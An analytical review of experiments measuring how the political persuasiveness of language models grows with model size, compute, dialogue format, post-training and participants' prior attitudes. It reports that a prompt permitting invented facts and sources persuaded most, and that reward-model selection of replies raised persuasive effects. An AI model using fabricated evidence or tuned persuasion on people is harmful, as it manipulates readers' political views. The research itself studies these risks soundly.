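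Hackenburg and colleagues hold this claim "lightly". They designed the experiment to measure the slope rather than explain it, and they did not plan this analysis in advance. They also could not randomly assign task completion. A model that stays on topic more reliably is probably better at other things too, such as recalling relevant facts or anticipating what a sceptical reader will think. If one of those skills is what makes the messages persuasive, adjusting for task completion would still shrink the slope, because the score would be a proxy for that unmeasured skill.

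Size and task completion rise together over much of the range, so relatively few models differ in size but share a score. An estimate based on so few comparisons is likely to be imprecise, and a slope that is not significantly different from zero may still be positive. The score also can't distinguish an adequate message from an excellent one, since both get 3 points. A more convincing test would be to randomly show people either failed or successful messages from a single model and see whether the difference in persuasion is as large as the gap between small and large models.

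### A slope fitted across a threshold

Task completion is only a tentative explanation, but it affects how to interpret the published slope. Fourteen of the 24 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and on a logarithmic axis the range from 70 million to 7 billion is longer than the range from 7 billion to 300 billion. Much of the slope therefore comes from the smaller models, some of which often failed to write a usable message.

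Four imaginary models show what this can do to a fitted line:

| Parameters | Persuasive effect | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 1 billion | 5 pp | 4.2 pp |
| 10 billion | 9 pp | 7.3 pp |
| 100 billion | 9 pp | 10.4 pp |

The best straight line rises by 3.1 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the published 2.9, and fits fairly well. But the effect did not grow over the last tenfold increase. If persuasiveness has levelled off, a model with a trillion parameters will also have an effect of 9 pp, whereas the line predicts 13.5. The slope would be 5 pp if fitted to only the two smallest models, and zero if fitted to only the two largest.

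The published slope therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included. Testing more tiny models that write gibberish, or more large ones, would lengthen the flat stretch at that end of the size range. Either could lower the average slope without changing how persuasive any given model is. Dropping Pythia-70M does not solve this, because several other models with around a billion parameters or fewer remain. A more informative check would estimate the slope only among models that complete the task nearly every time, with enough readers per model to detect a gap of 1 or 2 percentage points.

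The threshold also depends on the task. Writing 200 coherent words for the assigned side of an issue is easy enough that some 2024 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did it about as persuasively as the largest ones. On a harder persuasive task, models could need to be larger to succeed, so the slope would stay steep over sizes where it has already flattened here.

### The ten issues

The issues came from ISideWith.com, a website that lists popular American political questions. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand had used them in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), which tested 48 human-written messages on 24 policy issues. Hackenburg and colleagues used those results to find issues on which people could be persuaded and party averages were moderate. They also wanted a mix of liberal and conservative stances, and of more and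 less polarized topics. The human-written messages in the 2024 experiment also came from the 2023 study.

| Domain | What the messages argued |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | Require people to work in order to receive Medicaid |
| Healthcare | Allow assisted suicide for terminally ill patients |
| Healthcare | Increase privatization of veterans' healthcare |
| Employment | Move public workers' pensions into privately managed accounts |
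| Employment | Do not allow affirmative action programmes |
| Criminal justice | Do not deny convicted felons the vote |
| Criminal justice | Do not ban solitary confinement for juveniles |
| Immigration | Adopt more restrictions at the border |
| Foreign policy | Do not decrease spending on foreign aid |
| Democracy | Abolish the electoral college |

Every message on an issue argued for the same side. The affirmative action results, for example, come only from arguments against it, and arguments in favour might have had a different average effect and slope. Three stances are double negatives, such as not *denying* felons the vote. A small model could easily misread these and argue for the wrong side, which would make the slope on those issues steeper for reasons unrelated to how people think about them. The researchers have published all 720 messages, so readers can check whether this happened.

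In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted a separate line for each issue and contrasted affirmative action with veterans' healthcare. Both the average effect and the gains from model size were larger for veterans' healthcare. They expected the averages to differ because earlier work suggests that people are easier to persuade on issues that get less public attention. The messages on both issues argued for conservative stances, and the participants leaned liberal, so the political direction of the argument probably doesn't explain the contrast. Familiarity might explain it, since many Americans have already heard the case against affirmative action and fewer have thought about who should run veterans' hospitals.

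The difference in slopes, measured in percentage points, is probably not just noise, though the researchers acknowledge that it may simply reflect the difference in average effects. Each issue had 72 model-written messages and about 1,950 people who read them. A rough calculation gives each issue's slope a standard error of about 0.4 pp per natural-log unit, less than half of the 0.87 by which true slopes are estimated to vary. Still, the researchers chose these two issues as illustrations because their lines looked different, and differences chosen that way tend to shrink in repeat experiments.

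### Anthropic's comparison of model generations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a single-message study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Its researchers deliberately chose topics on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as rules for space exploration and the regulation of AI companions. They used 56 claims, one on each side of 28 topics. The models wrote arguments of about 250 words, and 3,832 people took part.

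Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasiveness as the average change in rating. They used four prompts for each claim and averaged the results. The prompts asked for a compelling case, an expert's rhetoric, logical reasoning, or an argument that could include invented facts and sources. The prompt that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

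Among the study's compact models, Claude 3 Haiku was more persuasive than the older Claude Instant 1.2. Among its larger models, persuasiveness rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, whose arguments were not significantly less persuasive than human-written ones. Anthropic describes this as a scaling trend in which models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable.

These results can't yield a persuasion scaling slope because Anthropic did not report the models' parameter counts or training compute. The horizontal axis is a sequence of releases. A newer release may be larger, but it may also have better training data or post-training, and five models are too few to separate these causes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their open models identical instruction training to avoid this problem. Both studies could be right if developers made each generation more persuasive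 mainly by training it better, while size alone brought diminishing returns.

The vertical axes differ as well. One step on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but converting the units does not by itself make the results comparable, because Anthropic had no control group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. Its control participants read attempts to refute indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their minds. Their responses are a poor guide to how much people's answers drift on questions they have barely considered, or how far people move their ratings because they think the researchers want them to. If the drift were the same size for every model, it would not change the models' ranking. That ranking is the result most worth keeping, though it comes from topics chosen because people would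 be easy to persuade on them.

### From political persuasion to single messages

The preprint of the 24-model experiment was titled *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*. Nine months later, the published title restricted the claim to "single-message political persuasion". Hackenburg and colleagues also softened their wording about task completion. In the preprint, they wrote that it "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, but in the published abstract they called it a "potential mediator". The data and main estimates were the same in both versions.

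According to the published paper, its results should hold for emails, text messages, short articles, social media posts and pamphlets written by models that have not been trained to persuade and have no information about the reader. The researchers estimate a ceiling of about 12 percentage points on the persuasive effect of such messages, averaged over issues. They expect that training a model specifically for persuasion could raise this ceiling, even if the relation between model size and persuasion kept the same shape.

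They are more cautious about dialogue. Earlier research had suggested that long conversations may persuade people more than fixed messages do, and that personalization may help more in conversation. Testing newer models does not by itself show whether dialogue or personalization changes the scaling slope. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Because they used only conversations, their results can't extend the scaling line for fixed messages or show how it differs from the line for dialogue.

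## Experiments with dialogue

Nearly everything known about the persuasion scaling slope in conversation comes from the three British studies, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025. The preprint appeared in July 2025, and *Science* published the work that December as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The slopes and differences below come from the preprint. The published abstract repeats the preprint's main totals and its largest gains from post-training (51%) and prompting (27%).

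### How the three studies fit together

| Study | Participants | Models | Issue stances | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,560 | 13, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to GPT-4o | 10 in the first conversation, 697 in the second | Measure the slope, then collect conversations to train on |
| 2 | 27,605 | 5, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.5 | 697 | Test training designed to make models persuasive |
| 3 | 19,812 | 4 commercial models | 697 | Test newer commercial models |

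The participant counts add up to 76,977, but some people may be counted more than once. Reading notes on the published paper give 42,357, which would make sense if many people took part in more than one study. The preprint also gives two totals for models, 17 and 19, which agree if Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size count as one.

Participants earned a fixed fee after completing two turns and could then leave. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Because they chose how long to talk, a larger model could be more persuasive partly by holding their attention longer, which a fixed 200-word message can hardly do. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out before giving a final answer, and the rate differed somewhat across conditions. The main results held when the researchers replaced the missing answers with these participants' initial ones.

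### Three slopes

To estimate the slope, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated each model's average effect in each study, leaving out versions they had trained to persuade. This gave 22 estimates, since some models appeared in more than one study. They then fitted a straight line relating the estimates to the logarithm of compute, with a separate intercept for each study. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better, so they kept the straight line.

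They also fitted one line to open models that they had trained themselves on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, and another to models with their developers' own post-training.

| Models | Slope per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

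The slope of 1.83 is the best estimate of the effect of model size alone, because every model used to estimate it had the same post-training. The only analysis the researchers planned in advance covered all models, but it is natural to analyze these models separately, and their identical training was part of the design.

The slope of 0.32 is much less informative because its interval includes both zero and, just barely, 1.83. When the researchers fitted both groups together, the slope for developers' versions was 1.41 pp lower, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.76 pp lower. So the slopes probably differ, but the difference could be anything from trivial to larger than either slope.

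### Post-training as a confound

As with Anthropic's comparison of Claude models, a line through commercial models can attribute the effects of post-training to size. The four models in Study 3 show how much this can matter:

| Model | Estimated compute (10^24 operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 38 | 8.62 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 38 | 11.76 pp |
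| GPT-4.5 | 210 | 10.51 pp |
| Grok-3-beta | 464 | 9.05 pp |

An unweighted line through all four falls by 0.7 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Without the March version of GPT-4o, the line rises by 0.7 pp. Without the August version, it falls by 2.4 pp. Whether larger models seem more or less persuasive therefore depends on which version of GPT-4o is included, although both are thought to be the same size.

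In a direct comparison, the March version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August version. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this difference is larger than the 3.19 pp their pooled line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, repeats the point in *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary of the findings.

With the slope of 1.83, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.66 pp, slightly more than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. That gap is only 3.14 pp if one subtracts their effects in the table instead of using the direct comparison. Depending on which figures one uses, the update to GPT-4o had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 50 to 160. Even a factor of 50 is a very large gain from a change that required no larger model, provided that the two versions are the same size.

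Post-training may also change the slope itself. In Study 2, the researchers trained a *reward model* to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This increased the persuasive effects of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B by an average of 2.32 pp. The 8B model's effect rose from about 6 to about 9 pp, so the 405B model probably gained less than the average. If so, the slope is shallower among models trained to persuade, but the size of the change is unclear because the figures are rounded.

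Later commercial models also vary. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues had Americans chat with one of four models that argued against a $15 minimum wage. The share of people who opposed it rose by 15.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 11.7 with GPT-4.1. The prompt that worked best in the British studies, which asks for facts and evidence, made some of these models more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so. A slope measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

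### Two issue sets behind one line

For the first conversation in Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issue stances from YouGov polls. They wanted varied policy areas, a balance of left and right, and moderate initial support.

For the larger set, the researchers collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and used GPT-4o to remove those that were irrelevant, too specific to Britain or about individual people, which left 384. GPT-4o also wrote 360 new stances, four on each of six sub-topics in 15 policy areas. After checking all 744 by hand, the researchers kept 697. They don't describe screening this set for initial support, so it may include many stances that people already strongly favoured or opposed.

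If people are generally harder to persuade on the 697 stances, every model in Studies 2 and 3 will have a lower effect, and the separate starting level for each study accounts for this difference. But if model size matters more on the ten moderate issues than on the 697 stances, the pooled slope will be a blend of the two slopes, because the starting levels don't account for differences in slope.

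The blend depends on how widely each study's models are spread along the compute axis. If every estimate counts equally, about 76% of the pooled slope comes from Study 1, where the conversations that measured the slope covered only the ten issues. For the open models the share is about 88%, and for the developers' versions it is about 32%. (These shares are calculated from the published compute figures, and the researchers' own weights may differ somewhat.)

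The groups with slopes of 1.83 and 0.32 differ in more than post-training. The open models argued mostly about the ten moderate issues, while the developers' versions argued mostly about the 697. The developers' versions also start at a much higher level of compute, so their slope would be lower if the gains from size shrink among large models. The two versions of GPT-4o are good evidence that post-training matters a great deal, because they argued about the same issues and are supposedly the same size, but this comparison doesn't rule out that the issues and the range of sizes also made a difference.

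Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B had the same post-training and both argued about the 697 stances, so comparing the slope between them with the slope on the ten issues would provide a partial check. Others could make this comparison because the researchers have published their materials.

The interval around 1.83 is also too narrow for claims about politics in general, because it leaves out the uncertainty from which ten issues the researchers happened to choose. In the American message experiment, the standard deviation of slopes across issues was 69% of the mean slope. If this ratio is the same for British conversations, the choice of ten issues adds a standard error of about 0.40 pp, compared with the 0.21 pp implied by the published interval. Combining the two standard errors would give a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 2.7 pp.

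### Conversations against 200-word messages

Study 3 repeated the 200-word message condition of Study 1, with GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-4o writing the messages. Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the approximate effect of each format:

| Model | Study | Message | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7.2 pp | 10.1 pp | 2.94 pp (41%) |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp | 3.60 pp (52%) |

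Both differences are significant (p < .001). In each study, the same model produced both formats and participants were randomly assigned to one, so this is strong evidence that these conversations persuaded people more than these messages did. A month after Study 1, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The follow-up analysis covered only GPT-4o, so it doesn't test whether larger models change opinions more durably.

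The table doesn't give a reliable estimate of the difference in slope between conversation and messages either. GPT-4.5 took about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, or 0.74 of a tenfold step, and its advantage was 0.66 pp greater in conversation than in messages. This gives a difference in slope of 0.89 pp per tenfold increase in compute, more than half of the pooled slope. If that estimate were reliable, persuasiveness would rise considerably more with model size in conversation than in messages.

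The figure is not reliable, because only one model wrote messages in each study. Other differences between the studies, including the issues, the participants and the models' post-training, could also have changed the gap between formats. For example, GPT-4.5's training may have made it better at conversation.

Chance could also produce a difference of 0.66 pp. About 5% of participants in Study 1, roughly 1,500 people, read a message. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the American experiment, and adjusting for their initial answers removed three quarters of the variance, the average for the message group alone would have a standard error of about 0.4 pp. The other three averages would add to the uncertainty.

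The conversations also contained far more text. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiments wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025 and 757 in November, over a median of seven turns. If the British conversations were similar, participants in them read three or four times as much as those who got a message. The extra 3 pp could come from the chance to reply or the additional arguments. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the models' advantage over human persuaders seemed to come from supplying more information quickly.

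### Experiments in which dialogue added little

In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two American experiments in which GPT-4 argued against each participant's own view. One was about immigration (1,862 people) and the other was about how far teachers should bring social and political topics into the classroom (1,819 people). Each experiment compared four kinds of persuasion:

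- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its position
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 offered no new arguments and asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Most of the persuasive effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The direct conversation was no more persuasive than the general message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest of the four. On immigration, it had no significant effect.

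Sample size doesn't fully explain the conflict with the British results. Argyle and colleagues had only a little over 300 people in each group, but they measured each person's change of opinion, which is less noisy than a single answer. They calculate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp, in which case they would probably have noticed an advantage of 3 pp.

However, the results are compatible in relative terms. The British conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages. If the general message has an effect of 3 pp, the same relative advantage would add only 1.2 to 1.6 pp, which is around or below what Argyle and colleagues could detect. Dialogue may therefore multiply a message's effect, adding few points where that effect is small.

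The effects were small even though all participants heard arguments against their own view, and people who heard such arguments in the British studies moved more than average. This may be partly because Argyle and colleagues deliberately chose divisive issues. GPT-4 also had information about the participant's background in both kinds of conversation but not when it wrote the general message, which gave the conversations an advantage unrelated to dialogue. Comparing the direct conversation with the tailored message is fairer, and their effects were also similar.

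The experiments used only two issues and one model, so they provide little evidence about other issues and none about scaling slopes. They do show that an advantage of around 3 percentage points for dialogue is not universal.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, kept the arguments the same across formats. In August 2025, some Americans chatted with GPT-4o about whether to reduce immigration, while others read a text listing the arguments that GPT-4o had been told to use. Both formats were meant to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and both reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points. The difference between them was not significant, but each group had fewer than 300 people, so Walter could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that much of dialogue's usual advantage comes from the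 number of arguments people see.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a contrasting result for beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who either read a fact sheet or chatted about an irrelevant topic. That comparison combines the two control groups, and the fact sheet was the same for everyone rather than written to answer each person's theory. The result is therefore better evidence of whether conversation works than of how much it adds to a good message.

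### Which format has the steeper slope

Comparing the American message slope, 2.90 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, with the British slopes per tenfold compute requires an assumption about how training text grows with model size. If the amount of text is proportional to parameters raised to the power p,

message slope per tenfold compute = 2.90 / (1 + p)

| Growth in text when parameters grow tenfold | Growth in compute | Message slope per tenfold compute | Compared with conversation slopes of 1.59 and 1.83 |
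|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 2.90 pp | Steeper than both |
| 1.8 times | 18 times | 2.31 pp | Steeper than both |
| 3.8 times | 38 times | 1.83 pp | Steeper than 1.59, equal to 1.83 |
| 6.7 times | 67 times | 1.59 pp | Equal to 1.59, shallower than 1.83 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 1.45 pp | Shallower than both |

The second row shows the average pattern among the ten open models in Study 1, based on their published parameter counts and compute, and is the most realistic row for those models. The pattern may differ for other families in the American experiment, such as Pythia and Falcon.

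If that row is right, the slope for messages is steeper by about 0.5 pp, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 1.7 pp. Most of that uncertainty comes from the wide interval on the American slope, so a better conversion would not show which format has the steeper slope.

The experiments also differ in much more than format:

| | American messages | British conversations |
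|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 70 million parameters | 500 million parameters |
| Largest open model | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Post-training of open models | 10,000 instructions with answers | 100,000 conversations |
| Instructions for persuading | Three plain requests | Eight strategies |
| Issues | Ten American | Ten British, then 697 more |

The smallest American models probably made the message slope steeper, because they often failed to write a usable message. Without them, the message slope might be lower than the conversation slope under more of the conversions in the table. The choice of issues could shift the difference between the slopes in either direction, since differences between two sets of ten issues can alone put the slopes about 0.9 pp apart.

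### Whether dialogue rewards size more

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the preprint that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". This is plausible because conversation also requires a model to understand objections, remember what it has already argued and find new evidence, and small models may fail at these tasks more often.

The best support is that Hackenburg and colleagues' best-fitting curve for the American messages levels off among the largest models, whereas the British line keeps rising by 1.59 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. But the American curve fitted only modestly better than a straight line, and the two projects tested different curves. A fair comparison would fit the same set of curves to both data sets.

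Results from the largest models give less support to the suggestion that dialogue brings large returns to model size. Most of the commercial models in the British studies are developers' versions with very high compute, and the slope among developers' versions was only 0.32 pp. Differences in post-training could explain the low slope, but the result gives no sign of large returns at the sizes that matter most for forecasts. The suggestion is a reasonable hypothesis with very little direct evidence.

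The study closest to a direct test is a simulation, *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which five models debated simulated people for six turns. The same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played all the simulated people and scored the persuader's success after every turn. Stronger models' scores kept rising as the debate went on, while weaker models' scores levelled off sooner. Longer conversations therefore widened the gap between models, as the hypothesis predicts.

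The "stronger" models may not be the larger ones, because developers keep the size of several of them secret. If "stronger" means scoring higher on the benchmark, the finding is partly circular, because a model that gains more over several turns will score higher. Simulated people may also change their minds differently from real people. Han and colleagues had five people hold 50 conversations with one persuading model, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people. The two sets of persuasion scores had a correlation of only about 0.45.

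No experiment with human participants seems to have crossed message format with model size by late 2026. Such an experiment would give open models of at least five sizes identical post-training, then have each model both write messages and hold conversations on the same issues. Researchers would randomly assign each participant a model, format and issue. They could then estimate how persuasion changes with model size in each format and test whether the two slopes differ. A third group could read fixed texts as long as a typical conversation, which would separate the effect of replying from the effect of reading more.

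By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 4,000 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope difference of 0.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute, and about 13,000 per format to detect a difference of 0.5 pp. This assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for initial opinions, and that the models vary in compute as much as the ten open models in Study 1. The true requirement is higher, because individual models and issues may suit one format better than the other for reasons unrelated to model size, and adding participants can't remove this error. Study 1, with 29,560 participants, was large enough for a useful version of this test.

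## Experiments on issues and prior attitudes

Persuasion works better on some issues than on others, but experiments often leave the reason unclear. The arguments for a stance may be weak or already familiar. Participants may already agree with it, or they may hold their views too firmly to change them. Differences in results between issues can therefore reflect the issues themselves, how much participants already agreed with the stance, or how firmly they held their views, and each could affect the persuasion scaling slope differently.

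### Issue, position and strength

People can hold the same position on a policy with very different strength. Two people may both rate a policy at 20 out of 100, one after years of campaigning against it and the other after ten seconds' thought. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured position and strength separately by asking 1,500 British adults what they thought of a policy, how confident they were in that opinion and how important the issue was to them. On scales from 0 to 100, support averaged 50, confidence about 63 and importance 43.

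The issue could change the slope because models differ in the facts they can supply. A large model may offer facts about an obscure policy that a small model can't supply and participants don't know. If the policy is familiar, a small model can repeat the standard case about as well as a large one, and participants have probably already heard it. This explanation is plausible, but the ten issues in the American message experiment are too few to test it.

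People's initial position on an issue could affect how much persuasion increases with model size, because a model must answer an opponent's objections but only needs to encourage someone who already agrees. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people with lower initial support mentally argued against the chatbot more. If larger models answer objections better, the increase should be steeper among opponents.

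A firm opinion could weaken persuasion in at least two ways. It might shrink every model's effect by the same proportion, which would make the slope shallower, or by the same number of points, which would leave the slope unchanged. Measuring only averages would hardly distinguish these cases.

Researchers can't randomly assign prior attitudes as easily as they can assign issues, but they can randomize which side the model argues, so that chance determines whether a participant starts out for or against that side. Attitude strength is harder to manipulate, and most researchers measure it or choose topics on which opinions tend to be strong. Most experiments on these questions used one model or several models of undisclosed size, so they show how average effects vary but provide only indirect evidence about how persuasion scales with model size.

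### Opinion strength in debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, made opinion strength part of their design. They randomly assigned 900 US residents to 12 conditions, which combined:

- two kinds of opponent, another participant or GPT-4
- two levels of information, in which the opponent either did or did not receive the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation
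- three kinds of topic, on which opinions were of low, medium or high strength

Each condition had 50 debates. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued a randomly assigned side in three timed rounds, and then rated the proposition again. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards their opponent's side. The baseline was a debate between two people without personal data, so the results compare GPT-4 with a human persuader rather than with no persuasion.

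When GPT-4 had personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in the human baseline (95% interval 26% to 161%). If half the people who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, 81% higher odds would put 64% above it. Without personal data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

The article originally reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in that comparison. After the correction, the odds were 49% higher with personal data than without, with an interval from −3% to 128% (P = 0.07). The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but only suggestive evidence that the data made the difference.

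On high-strength topics, GPT-4 with personal data had a 64% advantage over a human, with an interval from −15% to 216%. Salvi and colleagues describe the effect as strong on low- and medium-strength topics but not significant on high-strength ones. This is little evidence that firm opinions protect people from persuasion, because each kind of topic had only a third of the debates. By a rough calculation from the published interval, the advantage on high-strength topics would have needed to be about 92% to reach significance, so even an advantage equal to the overall figure of 81% would not have been significant. In the originally planned analysis, which left out human opponents with personal data, the effect was significant for all three kinds of topic.

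The measure of strength has problems too. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier report on the same experiment, explain how they sorted the topics. Twenty people rated their agreement with each proposition from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the distance of their answers from the neutral score:

strength of a topic = average of |3 − agreement|

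If everyone answers 3, the strength is 0. If half answer 1 and half answer 5, the strength is 2, the maximum, even though the average opinion is still neutral. The formula uses how extreme people's opinions are as a stand-in for how firmly they hold them.

The low-strength topics included whether the penny should stay in circulation, and the high-strength ones included whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Participants debated randomly assigned topics, so the three groups should be similar. But the topics differ in many ways besides opinion strength, including how much news coverage they get and how closely they follow party lines, and random assignment cannot show which of these differences matters.

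Participants' own attitudes also matched the topic groups poorly. In the 2024 report, Salvi and colleagues calculated how far each participant's pre-debate score was from neutral. This distance was a far better predictor than topic group of whether people changed their answer. People one step from neutral had 73% higher odds of changing than people at neutral, while people at either end of the scale were about as likely to change as those at neutral. These results are observational and count changes in both directions, including movement away from the persuader. They suggest that the average strength of views on a topic is a poor guide to how firmly a particular participant holds a view.

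Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so GPT-4 argued against some participants' real opinions and in favour of others'. Participants also had to argue a side themselves, which complicates the comparison between these groups. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people on average moved towards the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because they persuaded themselves.

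### Larger effects among initial opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues have the largest data set on the position of prior attitudes. Using all 76,977 participants in the British conversation studies, they looked for the combination of model, prompt, personalization and post-training that persuaded people most. Their method chose the best conditions in one part of the data and measured the effect in another, which keeps lucky results from inflating the estimate. They then compared everyone with the people who had initially disagreed with the stance:

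| Conditions | All participants | Initial opponents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4 pp | 15.2 pp | 1.6 |
| Most persuasive | 15.9 pp | 26.5 pp | 1.7 |
| Gain | 6.5 pp | 11.3 pp | 1.7 |

The column for all participants includes opponents, so the difference between opponents and everyone else must be larger than the difference between the two columns. Assuming 40% of participants were opponents, the effect among the rest would be about 5.5 pp in the average conditions and 8.8 pp in the most persuasive ones.

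The bottom row is the most relevant to scaling. Better persuasion gained many more points among opponents than in the whole sample, but the proportional gains were similar, at 74% and 69%. Effects therefore seem to have been larger among opponents by a roughly constant factor. If the same is true of gains from model size, the slope in percentage points would be about 1.6 times as steep among opponents as in the whole sample. For the identically trained open models, that would mean about 3.0 pp per tenfold increase in compute instead of 1.83.

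This size is a guess, because the most persuasive conditions differ from the average ones in several ways. But the first British study could test it, since everyone rated the stance before the conversation. Under the same assumptions, the slope would be about 1.9 pp steeper among opponents than among other participants. The published interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.4 pp for that comparison, so a difference this large should be easy to detect.

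Opponents may move further because they have more of the scale left to move along. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked the same kind of questions of a similar British sample, whose initial agreement averaged 50 with a standard deviation of about 26 points. With that spread, people below 50 would have about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much room to move as the average participant. This extra room could explain much of the ratio of 1.6 to 1.7 if people move a fixed share of the distance to full agreement.

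Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomize who opposed a stance, so opponents may differ from supporters in party, age or knowledge. Most conversations were about a stance drawn from a set of 697, so opponents were also more likely to be discussing unpopular policies. A larger effect among opponents could partly come from the policies or the kind of people who oppose them.

### AI's advantage over expert humans

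*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares leading commercial models with human persuaders, including championship debaters. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI or a human and calculated AI's advantage as its persuasive effect minus that of the humans. They recorded prior attitudes but did not randomize them.

AI's advantage was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, where people were more opposed than most of the sample, and 3.7 pp at the 75th percentile. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

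The researchers note that people who already agree have less room to move, which may partly explain why AI's advantage was smaller among them. The advantage was 2.4 times as large at the 25th percentile of initial agreement as at the 75th. If initial agreement was spread as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's sample, someone at the 25th percentile had about twice as much room to move as someone at the 75th, so room alone could explain most of the difference.

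Of the 14 participant characteristics the researchers tested, only one other, prior knowledge of the issue, significantly changed the advantage after they corrected for the number of tests. It made a much smaller difference (7.0 against 5.4 pp). Knowledge is not the same as strength, but people who know more about an issue have probably thought about it more.

AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Chance is unlikely to explain this whole range. Each issue had roughly 650 conversations with AI and 420 with humans in the first two experiments. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for initial opinions, chance alone would spread ten estimates over about 3 pp, less than half the observed range of 6.6 pp.

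The published comparison of models with human persuaders by issue cannot be used to measure the gain from model size, because it combines several leading models whose developers do not disclose model sizes. Researchers could measure that gain by testing a small and a large model against the same human persuaders on the same issue. The human effect would cancel out, so the difference between the two models' advantages over humans would be the gain from size. Human persuaders could then also serve as a common baseline for models tested at different times.

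Differences between issues in AI's advantage over humans don't show where AI was most persuasive. Suppose humans have an effect of 4 pp on one issue and 11 pp on another, while AI has an effect of 14 pp on both (invented figures). AI's advantage would be 10 pp on the first issue and 3 pp on the second, entirely because the humans did worse on the first. This is a concern because the debaters picked the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and they may have judged this better for some stances than for others.

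Comparing AI with humans doesn't show that stronger persuaders gain most among opponents, because humans are a poor stand-in for a weak model. AI lost its advantage over the best human group when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Even a small model can write long replies quickly, so this part of AI's advantage may have little to do with model size.

### Choosing sixty persuadable stances

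Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wanted to know whether people resist a chatbot when they learn what it is trying to do. They needed issues on which chatbots do persuade people, so they ranked 688 stances from the British conversation data by persuasive effect. The ranking slightly penalized near-duplicates and stances with very high or low initial agreement. They took four stances from each of 15 policy areas, including at least one that leaned Labour and one that leaned Conservative.

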